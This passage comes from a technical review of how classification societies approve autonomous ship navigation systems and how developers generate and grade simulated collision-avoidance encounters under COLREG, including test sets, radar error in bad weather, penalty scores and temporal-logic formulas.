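ABS published more about POSH Harvest, a harbour tug fitted with an ST Engineering system. *Approval-in-Principle for Autonomous Tugboat* reports that ABS engineers approved the concept of operations, the risk assessments and the test procedures. ABS surveyors watched simulation tests and then, in October 2020, trials in a designated part of the port of Singapore. The tug went through three COLREG situations: overtaking, head-on and crossing. The case study doesn't say whether the tug was the give-way or the stand-on ship in the crossing, or whether any other vessel broke the rules. If none did,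 the trials left out the difficult part of rule 17. The case study also gives no simulation results.

This tug had sailed with its system before it received an approval in principle. Austal, an Australian shipbuilder, received one from DNV in 2025 for a controller that still needed development, verification and validation, according to Naval Today's *Austal receives DNV’s nod for safety control system*. The controller sits between the navigation software and the ship's machinery, and checks that each request is valid and safe and that the ship stays within its operational envelope. Austal pointed to a patrol boat trial conducted alongside DNV in 2024, but the article includes no test results for the controller. Other software chooses the manoeuvres, so the approval is no evidence about collision avoidance.

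The statement of compliance that DNV gave Ocean Infinity in 2024 is further along because it involved a finished ship. It covers remote support for the company's 78-metre offshore survey vessels, one of which, Armada 78 03, completed the upgrade and verification, according to Offshore Energy. The statement let the company start moving marine tasks ashore. DNV's announcement doesn't list those tasks or the tests behind them, so another operator couldn't use it to judge how much evidence a similar fleet would need.

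Companies have understandable reasons to keep test data private, and DNV and ABS may have seen far more of it than they published. But people outside these projects can trust the result only as much as they trust the classification society.

### Who pays the assessor

Shipowners and manufacturers pay the societies that assess them, so a society that demands an expensive simulation campaign may lose the client to one that demands less. DNV advertises its autonomy team as "the best choice to approve and follow-up autoremote vessels". Members of its approval team also advise flag administrations in IMO's discussions of the MASS Code, so DNV has some say in the rules it applies.

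Societies also help develop the designs. DNV and the German shipyard Fassmer agreed in September 2026 to "jointly develop and classify" vessels for navies and governments, according to Naval News' *DNV and Fassmer to Cooperate on Autonomous Naval Vessels* (2026). ABS has joined a shipowner, a shipyard and Avikus in a study of an ore carrier whose bridge would be empty in low-risk conditions on the open ocean. ABS will review the concept independently before all four partners refine it together, according to MarineLink's *ABS and Partners to Develop Conditional Unmanned Bridge* (2026).

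The clearest case is HiNAS Control, whose developer, Avikus, says it worked with DNV for more than three years to define the product's safety requirements and verification framework. This may have been the only way to begin, since nobody had type-approved such a system before and Avikus knew the most about it. But requirements written around one product may miss failures that its designers overlooked. None of this shows that a classification society has approved an unsafe system, though so little evidence is published that an outsider could hardly tell.

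The flag states that authorise classification societies are one check on them. More than 100 countries and regions have authorised ClassNK, according to MarineLink's *ClassNK Receives Authorization to Conduct Surveys on French-Flagged Vessels* (2026), and a government can question a society's findings or refuse to accept them. This check works where the government has its own specialists. Delegates warned at IMO that many administrations have few, and those administrations are the most likely to rely on a society's advice.

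Common standards are a better answer for the areas they cover. The International Association of Classification Societies (IACS) agrees on minimum requirements that its members put into their own rules. ABS has adopted those on computer systems and cyber resilience, and a client cannot avoid them by moving to another member. They govern how a developer builds and protects software, but well-documented, secure software can still turn a ship the wrong way in front of a ferry. Kei (2026), a vice president at ABS, says in *MASS Momentum* that there is no common benchmark for autonomous navigation itself. Societies can therefore still compete on how strictly they test collision avoidance.

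Liability gives a society another reason to be careful, though a weaker one than it may seem. In 1995 Britain's House of Lords held that a society whose surveyor had let a damaged ship sail owed no duty of care to the owners of the cargo lost with it. French courts were stricter. In 2012 France's highest court upheld the conviction of the Italian society RINA over the tanker Erika, which had broken up off Brittany. With navigation software, a claimant might also have to show that a competent assessor would have tested the encounter that led to the collision, which is difficult while the industry has no agreed set of encounters to test.

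Kei suggests standardised frameworks for virtual testing, which would help with most of these problems. If every society had to run the same core set of encounters, a client would gain less by switching societies, and a small flag administration could compare one product's results with another's. The set would have to change over time, or at least keep some encounters secret, because developers would otherwise tune their software to it.

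## From operational envelope to test encounters

Without an agreed set of test encounters, each developer has to derive its own. It must first define where and in what conditions the ship will sail. A ship on a sheltered route may never meet a dozen others at once, and if it does, its software should detect that it has reached its limits.

### Envelope, design domain and fallback

Chapter 8 of IMO's Code separates the limits of the ship from the limits of its individual systems. The operational envelope applies to the whole ship and covers the area of operation, weather, traffic, modes of operation and the division of tasks between people and machines. Each autonomous or remotely operated system also has an operational design domain, the conditions within which that system works as intended. These include internal conditions, such as a failed component, and external ones, such as wind. A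 system should be able to detect whether it is inside its domain.

A ship is in a degraded state if one system leaves its design domain but the ship as a whole can still operate within its envelope. If the ship cannot stay within the envelope, it should enter a fallback state that its designers defined in advance, and recover from there. If it deviates beyond the fallback state, a contingency plan takes over.

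An imaginary cargo ferry carries lorry trailers across a fjord with nobody aboard. Its cameras are designed for visibility of at least 2 kilometres. The operational envelope allows the ferry to sail in visibility as low as 500 metres if its radar works and it slows to 6 knots. Fog comes in during a crossing.

| Event | State | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Visibility is 5 km | Normal operation | The ferry sails at full speed |
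| Visibility falls to 1.5 km | Degraded: the cameras are outside their design domain, the ferry is inside its envelope | It slows to 6 knots and relies on radar |
| Visibility falls to 400 m | Fallback: the ferry can no longer stay within its envelope | It leaves the fairway, holds position with its thrusters and alerts the operator ashore |
| A thruster fails and the current carries the ferry towards the rocks | Beyond the fallback state | The operator follows the contingency plan, drops the anchor and calls a tug |

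If a faulty sensor reported 600 metres when visibility was 400, the ferry would sail on outside its envelope. The Code calls this an unsafe state. The ferry would also leave its envelope if the radar failed when visibility was 1.5 kilometres, even though that visibility is acceptable with working radar. Testers have to vary the conditions together because the limit on one can depend on another.

A fallback state can be dangerous too. *Safety Verification for Autonomous Ships* (Rokseth, Haugen and Utne) repeats a warning from earlier work that ships have no generally safe state. A stopped ship drifts, and in a fairway it obstructs other vessels. The Code calls for a risk assessment of each fallback state and a testable procedure for entering and leaving it. A good test for the ferry would have the fog thicken mid-crossing with other ships nearby. A simulation that began with the ferry already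 stopped would leave out the transition into the fallback state, which is the hardest part.

### From limits to parameter ranges

An annex to the Code suggests that the envelope might limit wind, sea state, visibility, water depth, current, daylight, radio coverage and traffic density. Its example for traffic is a cap on the number of ships within six nautical miles. Each limit gives testers one end of a range. If the ferry may sail in winds of up to 15 metres per second, they would sample winds from calm to 15, plus some stronger ones to check that the ferry detects when the wind exceeds the limit.

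Eight conditions with only five values each make 390,625 combinations, before counting variations in how the other ships behave. The envelope does little to limit this behaviour, since the applicant can state how many ships the ferry may meet but cannot control their speed, their angle of approach or whether they obey COLREG.

A narrow envelope may not reduce the testing much, because the applicant still has to test what happens when the ship leaves it. Suppose the applicant limits the ferry to three other ships within six miles. The ferry cannot stop a fourth from arriving, and when one does, the ferry has to enter a fallback state with four ships around it, which may be harder than sailing on.

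### Faults and unsafe decisions

Testers need a hazard analysis to determine which faults to introduce and which bad decisions to look for, because ranges of wind and visibility don't identify them. The Code refers applicants to STPA and RBAT, among other methods.

Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) treats an accident as a failure of control, so it can reveal dangerous interactions between parts that all work as designed. The analyst first lists the accidents and hazards to prevent, then draws a diagram of who or what controls each part of the ship. For each command in the diagram, the analyst asks whether it could be dangerous to omit it, give it at all, give it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or apply it for too long or too short a time. Finally, the analyst works out how each unsafe command could come about.

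Rokseth, Haugen and Utne applied STPA to an autonomous ship supervised by operators ashore. One unsafe command they found was a fallback instruction that asks the operator to take manual control in the middle of an evasive manoeuvre, when the operator cannot find a track that keeps a safe distance and obeys COLREG. A tester who thought only about angles and speeds would probably miss this case.

Another unsafe command was a route so close to an obstacle that a loss of manoeuvrability would bring the ship closer than the minimum allowed distance. Rokseth and colleagues concluded that the ship needs a function that continuously predicts the consequences of the worst single failure, much as dynamic positioning systems already do. They then analysed this function and found 28 ways it could wrongly approve a route.

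Rokseth and colleagues turned two of the 28 into test specifications but did not run the tests. In one of the two, the function underestimates how much power or steering a failure would take away. The test triggers each candidate failure in a detailed simulator, in as many machinery configurations as possible, and the function passes if its estimate is at least as severe as the simulated loss. At sea, the ship then sails in a straight line at fixed speed while testers trigger some of the same failures and compare the results with the simulator's. The case study is good evidence that STPA can lead to precise tests, but not that those tests find more faults than an experienced engineer's list would.

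RBAT, the Risk-Based Assessment Tool, is more of a checklist. EMSA, the European Union's maritime safety agency, commissioned it from DNV to help national administrations assess preliminary designs. *The Risk-Based Assessment Tool (RBAT) method description* (Kvinnesland, Hoem and colleagues, 2025) divides the work into 19 steps. The analyst takes one function, such as adjusting the ship's speed, and considers eight ways it could become unsafe, among them "not provided", "too much/too little" and "stops too soon". Each could have six kinds of cause, from a random hardware failure to a deliberate act, which makes 48 combinations per function.

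In the worked example, a ship manoeuvring in port fails to slow down and hits the dock, which could cause serious injuries. RBAT assigns a risk level based on how severe the accident could be, how often the ship is exposed to the danger and how well other safeguards would work. The scenario already specifies the function, the fault, the phase of the voyage and the object in the way, so a tester only has to add numbers to turn it into a test.

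When studying one function, an RBAT analyst assumes that related functions work as intended. Kvinnesland and colleagues have good reason for this assumption, since analysing every combination would be unmanageable, but it makes accidents with several contributing causes easier to miss.

*Safety Assessment of Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* (Hake, Austel and colleagues, 2025), from the German Aerospace Center, describes one such accident using fault trees that combine faults with environmental conditions. In the example, a faster ship is overtaking a 40-metre autonomous ship, and a current flows from astern. The autonomous ship's software doesn't account for the current, so it overestimates the ship's speed through the water. It uses that estimate to plan a last-moment turn and sets the engine power too low. A rudder needs water flowing past it to work, so the ship turns too little and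 the two collide.

To make a test from this, Hake and colleagues keep the current and the ships' movements but leave out the software's error, so the same test works for any navigation system. The own ship makes 5 knots and the overtaking ship 10, and they are due to collide in six minutes. The overtaking ship then turns away, but not far enough. A solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of constraints, generates as many versions of the overtaking ship's track as the testers want. The own ship must hold its course at first and act once the other ship's turn is clearly insufficient, which is the difficult part of rule 17.

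### Where the other encounters come from

Hazard analysis identifies encounters that are dangerous for a known reason. Developers also need many encounters that nobody has specifically chosen, because their software may fail where no analyst expects it to.

The easiest way to get test encounters is to have a person design a few by hand. *On the Verification and Validation of AI Navigation Algorithms* (Porres, Azimi and colleagues, 2021) found that published research relied heavily on this method. It examined 132 papers on ship navigation and collision avoidance from 2010 to 2020. Of these, 86 used simulations with between 1 and 12 scenarios, often standard situations designed by hand. Three used a real or model boat, and the other 43 had no verification or validation. Only 48% of the 132 papers took COLREG into account.

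A dozen runs can show that a new algorithm works in principle, which may be all its inventors wanted to show. But software that fails in one encounter out of 50 would have about a four-in-five chance of passing all 12 if the encounters were chosen at random. Porres and colleagues looked at research papers, so their count doesn't measure how thoroughly companies test commercial products. They were also promoting an alternative, a method that uses a neural network to pick out challenging cases, which they had already used to generate 6,000 scenarios for a single algorithm.

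Traffic records are more realistic than hand-drawn cases because they show the real mix of speeds and angles in the area where a ship will work. Researchers search AIS data for congested areas and close encounters, then recreate them in a simulator. But the recorded tracks include the crews' reactions. If two ships turned away from each other early, their tracks look harmless, so a tester has to cut the recording before the first turn and project both ships forward from there. The data also omits small boats without a transmitter.

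Accident reports describe encounters that were certainly dangerous, often in great detail. But there are few such reports, and they leave out the encounters that crews resolved without trouble.

A computer can also generate encounters systematically. *Ship traffic encounter scenarios generation* (Bolbot, Gkerekos and Theotokatos, 2021) proposes sampling many combinations, keeping those that meet fixed criteria for danger, classifying them with risk measures and then grouping similar encounters. Grouping greatly reduces the number of tests, but it relies on the software behaving alike in similar encounters, and small differences between them can matter a great deal.

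### Imazu's 22 situations and DNV's 55

The best-known test set in this field comes from Imazu's 1987 doctoral thesis. It has 22 situations in which a ship meets one, two or three others. Researchers still use them because they cover a range of COLREG duties and make it possible to test different algorithms on the same problems.

Pedersen and colleagues at DNV see two weaknesses in the set. Imazu fixed each ship's position, course and speed, although a slight change in any of them can completely alter what the software does. In cases with several target ships, all of them are due to hit the own ship at the same place and time, which rarely happens in real traffic. This may also make some cases too easy, because one large turn away from the common meeting point could solve the whole problem, while ships that arrive one after another may require several decisions.

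As a replacement, Pedersen and colleagues offer 55 standard situations built from five types of encounter. The table gives the settings for the simplest version of each type, which has a single target ship. Bearings run clockwise from the own ship's bow, and a relative speed of 1.2 means the target is 20% faster than the own ship.

| Encounter | Own ship's duty | Bearing of target | Relative speed | Minutes to meeting |
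|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head-on | Turn to starboard | 2° | 1.2 | 15 |
| Crossing, give-way | Keep clear | 20° | 0.8 | 12 |
| Crossing, stand-on | Hold course and speed | 330° | 0.6 | 17 |
| Overtaking, give-way | Keep clear | 15° | 0.5 | 14 |
| Overtaking, stand-on | Hold course and speed | 195° | 1.6 | 19 |

The total of 55 is the number of ways to combine these types for up to three target ships, if a type may occur more than once. There are 5 situations with one target, 15 with two and 35 with three. A fourth target would add 70. The set therefore covers every combination of duties for up to three targets, but includes only one choice of angles, speeds and times for each.

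Pedersen and colleagues intend the 55 situations as a quick first screening. If the software fails in any of them, the developer has to correct it and run the set again. Software that passes goes on to a much larger number of variations, which DNV's traffic generator produces as follows:

1. The user sets the own ship's position, course and speed, and the number and types of encounters.
2. For each encounter, the program picks a time between 10 and 20 minutes ahead and calculates where the own ship will be if it holds its course and speed.
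3. It draws a circle around that point and places the target ship somewhere inside it at the chosen time.
4. It picks the target's initial bearing and its speed to suit the type of encounter, unless the user has specified them.
5. It works backwards to find where the target must start.
6. It checks that the result is the type of encounter the user asked for and that the target's path does not cross land. If either check fails, it tries again.

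Because each encounter has its own meeting time, the target ships need not all arrive together as they do in Imazu's situations.

Step 5 is a triangle problem. Let r be the distance the own ship covers before the meeting, q the distance the target covers, and β the target's initial bearing. If the circle has shrunk to a point, the initial distance s between the ships satisfies

q² = r² + s² − 2rs cos β

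This equation does not always have a solution. For instance, a target moving at half the own ship's speed can only meet it from within 30 degrees of the bow, so the program has to reject wider bearings and draw again.

Anyone can download the program, and DNV's *Automatic generation of ship traffic situations from a set of predefined situations* explains how to install it. Users can request several situations of one type at once or specify a range, such as crossing ships on bearings between 45 and 120 degrees. However, the settings shown in DNV's *Input files* give the circle a radius of zero and switch off the check for land, so a user who kept them would generate only exact collision courses, some of which might cross land.

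The standard set is also limited to power-driven ships in sight of one another. In thick fog ships may not see each other, and COLREG's rule 19 then applies instead of rules 13 to 17. Under rule 19 no ship has a duty to stand on. The imaginary ferry, which may sail in visibility of 500 metres, would therefore need a further set of encounters designed for rule 19, not just the same 55 with fog added.

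### One encounter, three target speeds

A simple crossing shows how much a small change can matter. The own ship sails north at 10 knots and covers 2.5 nautical miles in 15 minutes. A target ship heading west at 12 knots covers 3 nautical miles in the same time, so it must start 3 miles east of the meeting point to meet the own ship.

The target starts 3 miles east and 2.5 miles north of the own ship. Its bearing is arctan(3/2.5), or about 50 degrees, and its distance is √(3² + 2.5²), or about 3.9 miles. It lies on the own ship's starboard side, so the own ship must give way under rule 15.

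Now let the target's speed be w knots and suppose the own ship turns θ degrees to starboard at the very start, keeping its speed. The target's velocity relative to the own ship is −(w + 10 sin θ) knots towards the east and −10 cos θ towards the north. The closest distance between the ships, in nautical miles, is then

d = |2.5(w + 10 sin θ) − 30 cos θ| / √((w + 10 sin θ)² + (10 cos θ)²)

| Target's speed | No turn | 10° turn to starboard | 30° turn to starboard |
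|---|---|---|---|
| 11 knots | 0.17 (target passes astern) | 0.14 | 0.77 |
| 12 knots | 0 (collision) | 0.28 | 0.87 |
| 13 knots | 0.15 (target passes ahead) | 0.41 | 0.95 |

At 12 or 13 knots, even a small turn to starboard helps. At 11 knots, a turn of 10 degrees brings the ships closer together than no turn at all. Without a turn, the own ship would cross just ahead of the target. A turn of a little over 5 degrees would cause a collision, and a turn of 10 degrees makes the own ship pass close behind the target. A turn of 30 degrees is large enough to avoid this problem at all three speeds.

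A developer who tested only the exact collision course would see the small turn help and have no reason to suspect that it can do harm. A meeting circle in the generator with a radius of a few tenths of a mile would produce cases like the other two.

A small change of angle can reverse the own ship's duty. The generator treats two ships as head-on if their courses are within 5 degrees of opposite, though the user can change this limit. If a ship approaches slightly to port and just inside the limit, the own ship has to turn to starboard. Just outside it, the same ship counts as crossing from port, and the own ship has to hold its course. COLREG requires a navigator in doubt to assume a head-on situation, but the software still needs a threshold for doubt, and testers should try encounters on both sides of it.

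### Rain, fog and shallow water

In the crossing above, the software needs to know the target's speed to within about a knot to tell whether the target will pass ahead or astern. The radar may not be that accurate in heavy rain. Patil, Sudharsan and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *A Robust Simulation Framework for Verification and Validation of Autonomous Maritime Navigation* by adding weather to an Imazu situation. They work at Texas A&M University and at ABS, which supported the project.

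In their simulator, a tester sets rain, fog and sea state on scales from 0 to 10. Rain and fog weaken the radar echo, and a weaker echo makes the measurements less accurate. The standard deviation of the measured distance is

σ = c / (2B√(2S))

where c is the speed of light, B the radar's bandwidth and S the strength of the echo relative to the noise. If S falls to a hundredth, the error becomes ten times larger. The simulator adds random errors of this size to the target's true position, and does the same for its velocity. It also includes depth data for the ports of Houston and Los Angeles, so the navigation software can treat shallow areas as obstacles, and the simulated waves change with the depth.

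Patil and colleagues report results for one situation, in which a 175-metre container ship off Los Angeles meets one ship crossing from starboard and another head-on. All three start at 10 metres per second, or about 19 knots. If the container ship starts where Imazu's layout implies, all three are due at the same point after 350 seconds, the coincidence that Pedersen and colleagues criticised.

| Weather | Rain | Closest distance to crossing ship | Closest distance to head-on ship |
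|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | None | 606 m | 701 m |
| Moderate | 50 mm/h | 607 m | 784 m |
| Severe | 100 mm/h | 610 m | 1,137 m |

The own ship kept further away from other ships in worse weather because it was reacting to errors in their measured positions and speeds. A test that measured only passing distance would therefore have given severe weather the best score. In severe weather, the position errors reached about 60 metres and the speed errors about 15 metres per second, so a ship moving at 10 metres per second could appear to be going backwards. The collision alarm switched on and off while the other ships were still outside the zone in which it should have reacted. The own ship turned early and by as much as 55 degrees, compared with 31.5 in ideal weather. Patil and colleagues warn that such unnecessary manoeuvres could be hazardous in dense traffic.

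Patil and colleagues also varied the radar's power in severe weather. The own ship passed the head-on ship at 771 metres with a high-power radar, close to the distances in better weather, at 1,137 metres with the nominal radar, and at 1,089 metres with a low-power one. The low-power radar caused more false alarms than the nominal one, yet the passing distance was 48 metres smaller. That difference may be chance, because they give only one figure for each setting and the measurement errors are random. The effect of severe weather on the alarms is much more convincing, because they can trace it step by step from the weakened echo to the early turn.

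The "severe" case has extreme rain but waves of only 1.5 metres, which are small for a ship of this size, so the results mainly concern radar. Patil and colleagues also do not compare runs with and without shallow water. In a narrow fjord, depth could matter more than rain, because a ship usually gives way to a crossing ship by making a large turn to starboard, which might put it aground.

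## Judging a simulated encounter against the collision regulations

A developer who simulates thousands of encounters cannot ask a captain to watch each one, so a program, called the evaluator, has to grade them. If it only counted collisions, it would treat a pass at 20 metres as a success. Passing distance alone can mislead too, as the simulations in heavy rain showed. The evaluator therefore also has to check whether the ship obeyed COLREG. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (2025) cites an analysis of 513 reported collisions in which COLREG violations were the largest contributing factor.

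### Where the rules leave room for judgement

COLREG's drafters wrote for officers who could weigh the circumstances, and they put no numbers on phrases such as "ample time", "safe distance" and "readily apparent". Rule 2 lets a ship depart from the other rules to avoid immediate danger but, as Porathe (2019) points out in *Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS) and the COLREGS*, it does not specify how many miles or minutes away that danger begins.

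Courts and seafarers have supplied some of the missing numbers. *Quantifying Protocol Evaluation for Autonomous Collision Avoidance* (Woerner, Benjamin and colleagues, 2018) reports that the smallest turn that counts as "apparent" is 35 degrees in case law and often 30 in common practice. Porathe quotes advice from the Nautical Institute, a professional body for seafarers, to pass other ships at two nautical miles on the open sea and one in restricted waters, though neither distance would suit a ferry in a fjord a mile wide.

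The limit between head-on and crossing encounters also varies between tools. Woerner and colleagues set it at 13 degrees, while Pedersen and colleagues chose 5 degrees for DNV's traffic generator. Suppose another ship approaches from 8 degrees to port of the own ship's bow, and the own ship lies 8 degrees off the other's bow. A large turn to starboard would be correct under the 13-degree limit but would breach rule 17 under the 5-degree limit, so two certifiers could reach opposite verdicts on the same software.

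The steering rules cover only pairs of ships, so in a three-ship encounter the evaluator has to grade the own ship's conduct towards each of the other two separately, then decide how to interpret the two grades together.

### Penalty scores

A simulated run can be graded like a driving test, starting from full marks and deducting points for faults. *Multi-contact protocol-constrained collision avoidance for autonomous marine vehicles* (Woerner, 2016) set out this approach, and *Towards simulation-based verification of autonomous navigation systems* (Pedersen, Glomsrud and colleagues, 2020) used it in a prototype test system that automatically assessed safety and COLREG compliance.

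In the 2018 version, each encounter gets a safety score and a separate compliance score, both from 0 to 100%. The safety score begins with the distance at the closest point of approach. The certifier sets four distances: preferred, minimum acceptable, near miss and collision. The score falls from 100% at the preferred distance to zero at the collision distance.

The angle matters too, because crossing just ahead of another ship's bow is more dangerous than passing behind its stern at the same distance. Let α be the angle between the other ship's bow and the direction in which the own ship lies at the closest point. For angles below 80 degrees, Woerner and colleagues suggest the factor

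(1 − cos α) / (1 − cos 80°)

and for larger angles they use 1. If the other ship points straight at the own ship, the factor is zero. At 40 degrees it is 0.28. A matching factor covers the direction of the own ship's bow.

The certifier also chooses how to combine the distance and angle scores. A run with 100% for distance and 28% for angle scores 64% if the evaluator averages the two, but only 28% if it multiplies them. Multiplication is safer for certification because, with averaging, a high distance score can offset a dangerous angle.

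The compliance score covers the manoeuvre itself. If the give-way ship detects the other at distance r₁ and turns at distance r₂, it receives (r₁ − r₂)/r₁ of the maximum deduction for delay. A ship that detects another at six miles and turns at three therefore receives half the maximum deduction. This formula favours turning as early as possible, even when the turn is unnecessary. The container ship in the simulated rainstorm, which turned early because of false alarms, could have scored well on it.

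A stand-on ship receives no deduction for a course change of up to 2 degrees. Beyond that, the deduction rises linearly to its maximum at 30 degrees. With the default maximum of 50 percentage points, a 16-degree change results in a deduction of 25 percentage points.

Woerner and colleagues deliberately leave the pass mark to the certifier, so a score of 70% has no meaning until the certifier sets one. That score may reflect several small faults or a single serious one.

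### Requirements as formulas

Signal temporal logic offers a built-in pass mark. A signal is any quantity the simulator records over time, such as the distance d between two ships. The simplest requirement compares a signal with a limit, for example d ≥ 0.5 nautical miles. Testers join such requirements with "and", "or" and "not", and add "always" (written G) or "eventually" (F), if necessary with a time window. For instance,

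G(d ≥ 0.5) ∧ F₍₀,₅₎(θ ≥ 30)

means that the distance never falls below half a mile, and that at some time in the first five minutes the ship is at least 30 degrees to starboard of its original course.

Each requirement also has a robustness score, which measures by how much a run satisfies or violates it:

| Requirement | Robustness score |
|---|---|
| d ≥ c at one moment | d − c |
| Not A | The score of A with its sign reversed |
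| A and B | The lower of the two scores |
| A or B | The higher of the two scores |
| Always A | The lowest score of A during the period |
| Eventually A | The highest score of A during the period |

If a ship must always stay at least 0.5 miles from another ship and its closest approach is 0.62 miles, the run scores 0.62 − 0.5 = 0.12. A positive score means the ship met the requirement. A closest approach of 0.45 miles would score −0.05, a failure. If the ship must also stay at least 0.3 miles from a shoal and its closest distance is 0.35 miles, that requirement scores 0.05. When the two requirements are joined by "and", the combined score is the lower of the two, 0.05, so a wide berth for the other ship cannot make up for a small margin at the shoal.

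Taking the lower score works less well when the scores have different units, because the choice of units can change the result even when the ship's behaviour is the same. Suppose the formula above used the turn instead of the shoal, and the ship's largest turn in the first five minutes was 35 degrees, giving a margin of 5 degrees. If distance is measured in nautical miles, the distance margin is 0.12, which is the lower score. In metres, the same distance margin is 222, so the lower score is the turn's 5.

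Changing units cannot turn a pass into a failure, because the score keeps its sign, but it does change which runs score lowest. This matters when a program uses low scores to choose the next tests, as Torben and colleagues (2022) did for a small high-speed vessel in *Automatic simulation-based testing of autonomous ships using Gaussian processes and temporal logic*.

The usual remedy is to divide each margin by a reference value and cap the result at −1 and 1. With references of 0.5 miles and 30 degrees, the distance scores 0.24 and the turn 0.17, so the turn is the weaker part of the run. If the reference for the turn were 15 degrees, it would score 0.33 and the distance would be weaker again. Scaling removes the units, but someone still has to decide how many degrees of turn matter as much as a tenth of a mile. The cap also hides some differences, because with a reference of 0.5 miles,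 passing at one mile and passing at five miles both score 1.

### Eight rules in the 2025 study

Krasowski and Althoff (2021), in *Temporal logic formalization of marine traffic rules*, expressed the rules for two power-driven ships in temporal logic. Pedersen, Vasanthan and colleagues (2025), in *Formalizing Testing of Collision Avoidance Systems using Signal Temporal Logic*, wrote formulas for eight rules, with particular attention to rule 17. Most of the formulas rely on a region around each ship whose length depends on the ship's speed. A second, longer region, 3.5 times the length in their test, sets the minimum distance for a well-timed manoeuvre.

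| Rule | What the formula checks |
|---|---|
| 2, responsibility | The regions around the two ships never touch |
| 6, safe speed | Speed stays between the minimum for manoeuvring and a limit that falls with poor visibility, dense traffic and nearness to land |
| 8, manner of manoeuvre | The longer regions never touch, the change of course or speed is large enough, and the ships pass at a safe distance |
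| 13, overtaking | The longer regions never touch |
| 14, head-on | The own ship turns to starboard, and the ships pass port side to port side |
| 15, crossing | The own ship leaves enough distance, again measured with the longer regions |
| 16, give-way ship | Much the same as rule 8 |
| 17, stand-on ship | The own ship holds course and speed until the other is close, never lets it come too close, and does not turn to port for a ship on its port side |

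When a ship makes several small changes of course, the formula for rule 8 counts only the first, so the ship cannot satisfy the formula by adding up turns that the other crew might not notice.

For rule 17, Pedersen and colleagues had to define "close". They assume that the two ships are on an exact collision course. If t minutes remain, the ships will meet at a point ahead of the own ship, at a distance equal to its speed times t. The other ship must now lie on a circle around that point, with a radius equal to its own speed times t. In their example the own ship makes 14 knots and the other 16, which gives these distances:

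| Minutes to collision | Circle's reach ahead of own ship | Circle's reach astern | Own ship's duty when the other comes inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 3.5 miles | 0.23 miles | May act |
| 5 | 2.5 miles | 0.17 miles | Must act |
| 2 | 1.0 mile | 0.07 miles | Should never have let this happen |

The innermost circle reaches only about 120 metres astern, less than the length of the 150-metre own ship in the simulation by Pedersen and colleagues. They therefore add more circles centred on the own ship, so that a ship slowly catching up from behind also has to keep a reasonable distance.

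### Three ships and two ways out

Pedersen and colleagues tried the formulas on one situation in open water. The own ship sails east, one ship approaches head-on, and another crosses from the north-west, on the own ship's port side. The own ship should turn to starboard for the first and hold its course for the second. The other two ships sail straight on, although each has a duty to manoeuvre.

In one run, the own ship turns directly to starboard, clears the head-on ship easily and passes close behind the crossing ship. In the other, it first makes a full circle, which gives the crossing ship time to move away, and then turns to starboard. The scores were:

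| Rule | Direct turn: head-on ship | Direct turn: crossing ship | Circle first: head-on ship | Circle first: crossing ship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 6 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 8 | 1.00 | −0.13 | 0.40 | 0.01 |
| 14 | 0.86 | – | 0.80 | – |
| 15 | – | −0.13 | – | 0.01 |
| 17 | – | −1.00 | – | 1.00 |

If the evaluator joins all the requirements with "and", the direct turn scores −1 and the circle scores 0.01, so only the circle passes, and only narrowly. The scores for the individual requirements are more useful to a developer than the verdict, because they show that the direct turn failed by coming too close to the crossing ship. But two tracks in one situation are not enough to show that the formulas would grade the other standard encounters sensibly.

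The circle's perfect score on rule 17 is odd, because a ship that turns through 360 degrees has not kept its course. Pedersen and colleagues do not explain the score. The crossing ship may already have been inside the seven-minute region, where the own ship may act, or the formula may compare only the first and last headings and so count a full circle as no change. Either way, the crossing ship's officer might struggle to guess what the own ship was doing. Porathe argues that autonomous ships must behave in ways that people on other ships can understand, but the eight formulas measure this only through the size and direction of a turn.

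In this situation the own ship could follow a track that satisfied every formula. Where no such track exists, the evaluator would fail every possible manoeuvre, including the one a good captain would choose. Rule 2 is meant for such cases, but its formula only checks that the ships stay apart and does not excuse a breach of another rule.

Ranking the rules is one way to build in that excuse. *Provable Traffic Rule Compliance in Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Open Sea* (Krasowski and Althoff, 2024) puts an emergency rule first, the duties to give way next and the duty to stand on last. If the other ship fails to act, the emergency rule calls for a last-minute manoeuvre to reduce the risk of collision. Part of the reasoning behind this order is that a later change of course can give the ships new duties, and Pedersen and colleagues object to that part. Under rule 13, an overtaking ship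 keeps its duty to give way until it is past and clear, even if its changed position makes it look like a crossing ship. An evaluator could fix this by recording how each encounter began.

Case law can also reduce the conflict. Woerner and colleagues report that courts have repeatedly read "course and speed" to include predictable manoeuvres that a ship needs to make for other reasons, such as slowing for a pilot or giving way to a third vessel. On that reading, the own ship's turn for the head-on ship would not in itself breach its duty to the crossing ship. The evaluator would still deduct points for passing too close.

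### When the stand-on ship must act

Rule 17 requires the stand-on ship to act once the give-way ship alone can no longer prevent a collision. Pedersen and colleagues illustrate this moment with the five-minute circle, but their formula uses only the seven-minute and two-minute regions. The stand-on ship could therefore hold its course until three minutes before a collision, turn just in time to keep the other ship out of the inner region, and still pass the test, though an officer might well judge that it had acted too late.

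A fixed time is also a poor substitute for the condition in the rule. A harbour tug may be able to turn clear in a minute, while a loaded tanker may need much longer. Pedersen and colleagues call their times examples, to be adjusted for ship type and manoeuvrability. This is difficult because the duty to act depends on what the *other* ship can still do, which the own ship's crew or software often has to guess.

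In a simulation, the tester knows how the target ship turns. The evaluator could go back through the run, simulate the target's best avoiding manoeuvre from each moment, and find the last moment at which it would have worked. The own ship's duty to act starts then. This would take more computing than using a fixed circle, but it follows the wording of the rule. A fair evaluator should also allow for the own ship's uncertainty, since its software lacks the tester's knowledge of the target.

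Once the stand-on ship is in extremis, meaning that a collision is imminent, Woerner and colleagues' evaluator stops deducting points for a necessary change of course and relies mainly on the safety score. It still penalises a turn to port for a crossing ship on the port side. They don't specify exactly when a ship is in extremis. An evaluator should also penalise a stand-on ship that does nothing at this stage, because courts have repeatedly held such ships partly responsible for the collision, usually for 25% of the fault.

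### Where local custom differs

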